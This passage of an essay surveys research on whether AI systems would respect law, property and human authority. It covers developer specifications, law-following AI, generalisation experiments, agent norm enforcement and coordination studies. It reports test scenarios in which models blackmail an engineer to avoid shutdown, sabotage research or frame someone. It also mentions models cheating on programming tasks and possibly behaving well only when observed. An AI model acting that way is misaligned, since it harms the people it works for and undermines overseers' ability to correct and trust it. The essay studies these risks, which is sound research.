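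He sees a strong possibility that an aligned superintelligence would instead obey the law and its company's rules, which is roughly what companies would ask of an AI that did a remote worker's job. He thinks superintelligence would follow such AIs too quickly for companies to change their approach. Officials would then ask these systems how to avoid disaster, and money and shares could keep their value as the old economy grew into the new one.

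One commenter objected that models do not follow their specifications even now, since they cheat on programming tasks, and said they have learned to behave well in familiar situations without internalising the rules. Another blamed the cheating on training that rewarded it, which would make it a fault that developers could correct. Alexander agreed that no present method ensures that good behaviour always carries over to situations unlike those in training. But he argued that if people survive superintelligence, somebody will have found a method that does, and he saw no reason why it should not be this one.

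Other commenters worried about who could edit the specification. Suppose the company tells its AI that the specification is whatever version appears at a web address with the company's digital signature. A chief executive who had kept a copy of the signing key could replace the text at the last moment, after a series of steps that each looked like routine administration. The researchers and officials whom Alexander expects to resist such a change could stop it only if they heard about it in time. The more faithfully the AI follows the specification, the more power the editor gains.

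### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Rozenshtein explains in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) that it is more than 20,000 words long and makes the company's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. Anthropic ranks above businesses that build on Claude, which rank above individual users. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, discussed the two stages of training that use the text with Rozenshtein and Frazier in *Scaling Laws* (2026).

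Some of the constitution's rules are absolute. One forbids Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The company's reasoning resembles Myerson's and Havel's. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse as those soldiers and officials could. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will support checks on power even where no law requires them, which could matter if a parliament lawfully voted away its own authority. Ordinary property has no absolute protection, and Claude has to weigh the rule of law against other values, such as people's welfare and freedom.

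OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions, putting the company's fixed rules first, then a developer's instructions, then a user's. Its models must not act illegally or pursue aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting computing power. OpenAI also tells them not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting a user on their own initiative. Lermen thinks this contradicts the hope that AIs will uphold property rights. An AI that followed the Model Spec would not steal the teacher's shares, but if another AI stole them, it might do nothing unless someone with authority over it asked for help.

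Both documents give humans final authority, but much of it belongs to the company and its customers. If the example society's parliament vetoed a use of the army and the company that built the military AI approved it, the company would be breaking the law. Its decision would hardly be legitimate, but the AI would have to reach that conclusion about its own maker.

The company's authority could also become ceremonial. If AI systems drafted each new specification, tested it and summarised the results, the staff who approved it would have little more control than the human judges who sign rulings that AI systems write.

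### Refusing illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, which is to place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights. These agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, should refuse to break a core set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law, whoever gives the order. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would stay loyal to their owners and break the law when they expected to get away with it.

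O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most in government, because soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders have been an important check on rulers. In the example society, a law-following system with a legal duty to collect the money owed to the teacher would collect it even if the electricity company's system offered it something in return for delaying. This would restore part of what she lost when AI systems replaced bailiffs.

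But a law-following AI would also carry out a law that abolished her dividend. India's government first stopped its payments to the former princes unlawfully, and a law-following AI running the treasury would have kept paying them. A year later Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments, and the AI would have stopped them at once.

Kolt uses the term "legal alignment" for a broader aim, in which AIs would also respect the values that keep legal institutions legitimate. Such an AI might warn people about a law that left their rights in place on paper but made them useless. He thinks the approach will be hard to extend to superintelligence, because people did not write existing law with such actors in mind. AIs will also help to write and interpret the rules they are supposed to follow.

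### Whether training carries over to new situations

None of these documents will protect anyone if models follow them only in situations like those in their training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reading a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In others, the AI has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

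Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers then gave it several kinds of extra training. The amounts in the table are in tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
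| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons in an answer therefore mattered more than the good behaviour alone. To produce the best examples with reasoning, the researchers told the model to work openly within society's rules. If it thought a rule unjust, it was to argue for changing it but leave the decision to humans. They removed this instruction before using the answers for training, so the model learned the attitude without the prompt. The teacher needs a similar attitude in the system that holds her shares.

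The advice conversations are the best evidence that training can carry over, because in them a user faces the dilemma and the model only has to talk, whereas in the tests the model has to act. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and when the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

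The same work shows how a company could wrongly conclude that its training had worked. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. If its respect for rules depends partly on playing a character called Claude, it might respect them less when running a tax office under another name.

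OpenAI got a more discouraging result with one of its own models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training the model on documents about AIs that behave well or badly. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but this effect tended to disappear after it learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, the model scored about the same whichever kind of document it had read. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right.

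Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models smaller than Anthropic's largest, and say the methods might work less well as models become more capable, although they have not yet seen this happen. They do not fully understand why training on documents works better than training on conversations, and they warn that other companies may get different results. They also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

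Even a low rate of misbehaviour may be too high for a system that holds a lot of property. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of stealing at each opportunity, the chance of at least one theft over 100 independent opportunities would be 63 per cent. The tests make misbehaviour unusually tempting, so ordinary work should present fewer such temptations. But a system that managed everyone's shares would face more of them than any human official.

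### Whether AIs would hold one another to a rule

An AI's own unwillingness restrains only that AI. If a less scrupulous one took the teacher's shares, she would need others to object.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, studied whether agents would correct one another. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a common-fund game in groups of four. The game was like the one Hugh-Jones and Perroni used, but without the robbery. In some versions the agents then rated one another, and a low rating reduced an agent's chance of joining good groups.

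The agents rated free riders lower, but the ratings barely changed what free riders contributed in the next round, with an estimated effect of 0.07. Letting a group talk before it contributed had an effect of 0.39, almost six times as large. Agents could be expelled, but fewer than 1 per cent were. The experiment used small models, far weaker than today's best, so newer agents might enforce rules more effectively. Agents also could not take what others had, so the experiment does not test whether AIs would defend one another's property.

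Muralidharan and colleagues also asked each agent privately what contribution was typical and what contribution was acceptable. The agents came to agree more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. A norm based mainly on what others do could collapse when their behaviour changes. When the researchers disrupted the groups, the agents' expectations recovered faster than their behaviour, so they could agree on a rule again before they followed it.

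In simulations described in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), committed minorities of models also overturned conventions that the others had settled on. Such a minority could help preserve human rights or help end them. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that simulations of this kind are still unreliable because the models behave inconsistently.

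### Which focal points models choose

AIs that wanted to keep a shared rule would still have to settle on the same one. The old land register could serve as that rule only if it stood out to them as it does to people. Researchers could use Schelling's method to check what stands out to present models.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 open questions, such as "name a city", to 16 models and 301 people in the United States. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match a partner they could not talk to. The table shows the most common answers to eight of the questions when the aim was to match.

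| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Car maker | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) |
| Positive number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) |
| Disease | Cancer (51%) | Influenza (33%) |
| Flower | Rose (84%) | Rose (94%) |
| Colour | Blue (60%) | Blue (82%) |

People matched one another 31 per cent of the time. Models matched copies of themselves 72 per cent of the time and other models 53 per cent. The models answered differently when they had to match, choosing 1 in 79 per cent of their answers, compared with about 6 per cent when they only had to name a number.

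The answers also show how a person and a model could fail to match. On the reported frequencies, two people would name the same car maker about 30 per cent of the time, a person and a model about 24 per cent, and two answers drawn at random from the models would match about 96 per cent of the time. The people answered in late November, which may explain their choice of month, and people from another country would probably have chosen different cities and cars.

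Models from different companies seem to agree less when a question is open. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test of five leading models on 75 prompts, the best model gave the same answer as 1.84 of the other four on average. The models agreed on Paris when asked for a European capital, but they did not all agree on prompts such as "an island".

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on two sets of matching questions, in which players try to choose the same option. People had answered one set in Amsterdam and the other in Nottingham. The main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam set but clearly worse on the Nottingham set. People in Nottingham used several kinds of cue, including cultural associations, while the most closely analysed model tended to choose whatever was central.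 Longer reasoning did not reliably help, but asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

That is mildly encouraging for old titles, which stand out because of their history. The models seem to contain a good deal of information about what matters to people but may not use it unless prompted. An AI trying to agree with other AIs would have less reason to prompt them.

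Aharon and colleagues also used a game closer to a dispute over property. Two players each decide who should get the disks on a board. If they agree about a disk, its new owner receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Against choices people had made earlier, an OpenAI model played much like a strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player, and both sides did well. But as in Schelling's games, the model could not take a disk without the other player's agreement, which a superintelligence might not need.

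People and models may also find it hard to build new conventions together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players described ambiguous shapes to each other over 50 turns. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent accuracy, and pairs of GPT-5 copies from 56 to 99 per cent. Mixed pairs improved only from 54 to about 70 per cent.

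People soon used short comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 kept giving long geometric descriptions. When the researchers told it to write more like a person, human-AI pairs improved but still did worse than pairs of people. If AIs settled legal questions mostly among themselves, phrases such as "fair payment" could likewise take on meanings that people did not share.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

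No model in these experiments had a real chance to take over and keep what it took, which is the situation that worries Lermen. A model might behave well in every test it can recognise as low-stakes and still act differently once nobody could punish it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour even in Claude Opus 4.5, and call aligning superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

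Testing may stop working as models improve. *Returning to ARC*, a post on approaches to AI safety, argues that at some point people will be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the post says it is plausible that present methods will all fail before AI is broadly superhuman. High scores on today's tests are therefore weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, and low scores are not decisive either, because later training may be better.

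The results are more informative about the models of the next few years, which will help to design the ones that follow. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on its respect for human rules, the chance that this respect survives is 60 per cent after ten generations and 36 per cent after twenty. Companies could improve these odds by testing each new model against the last and refusing to release any that had changed for the worse, but only while their staff can understand the test results.
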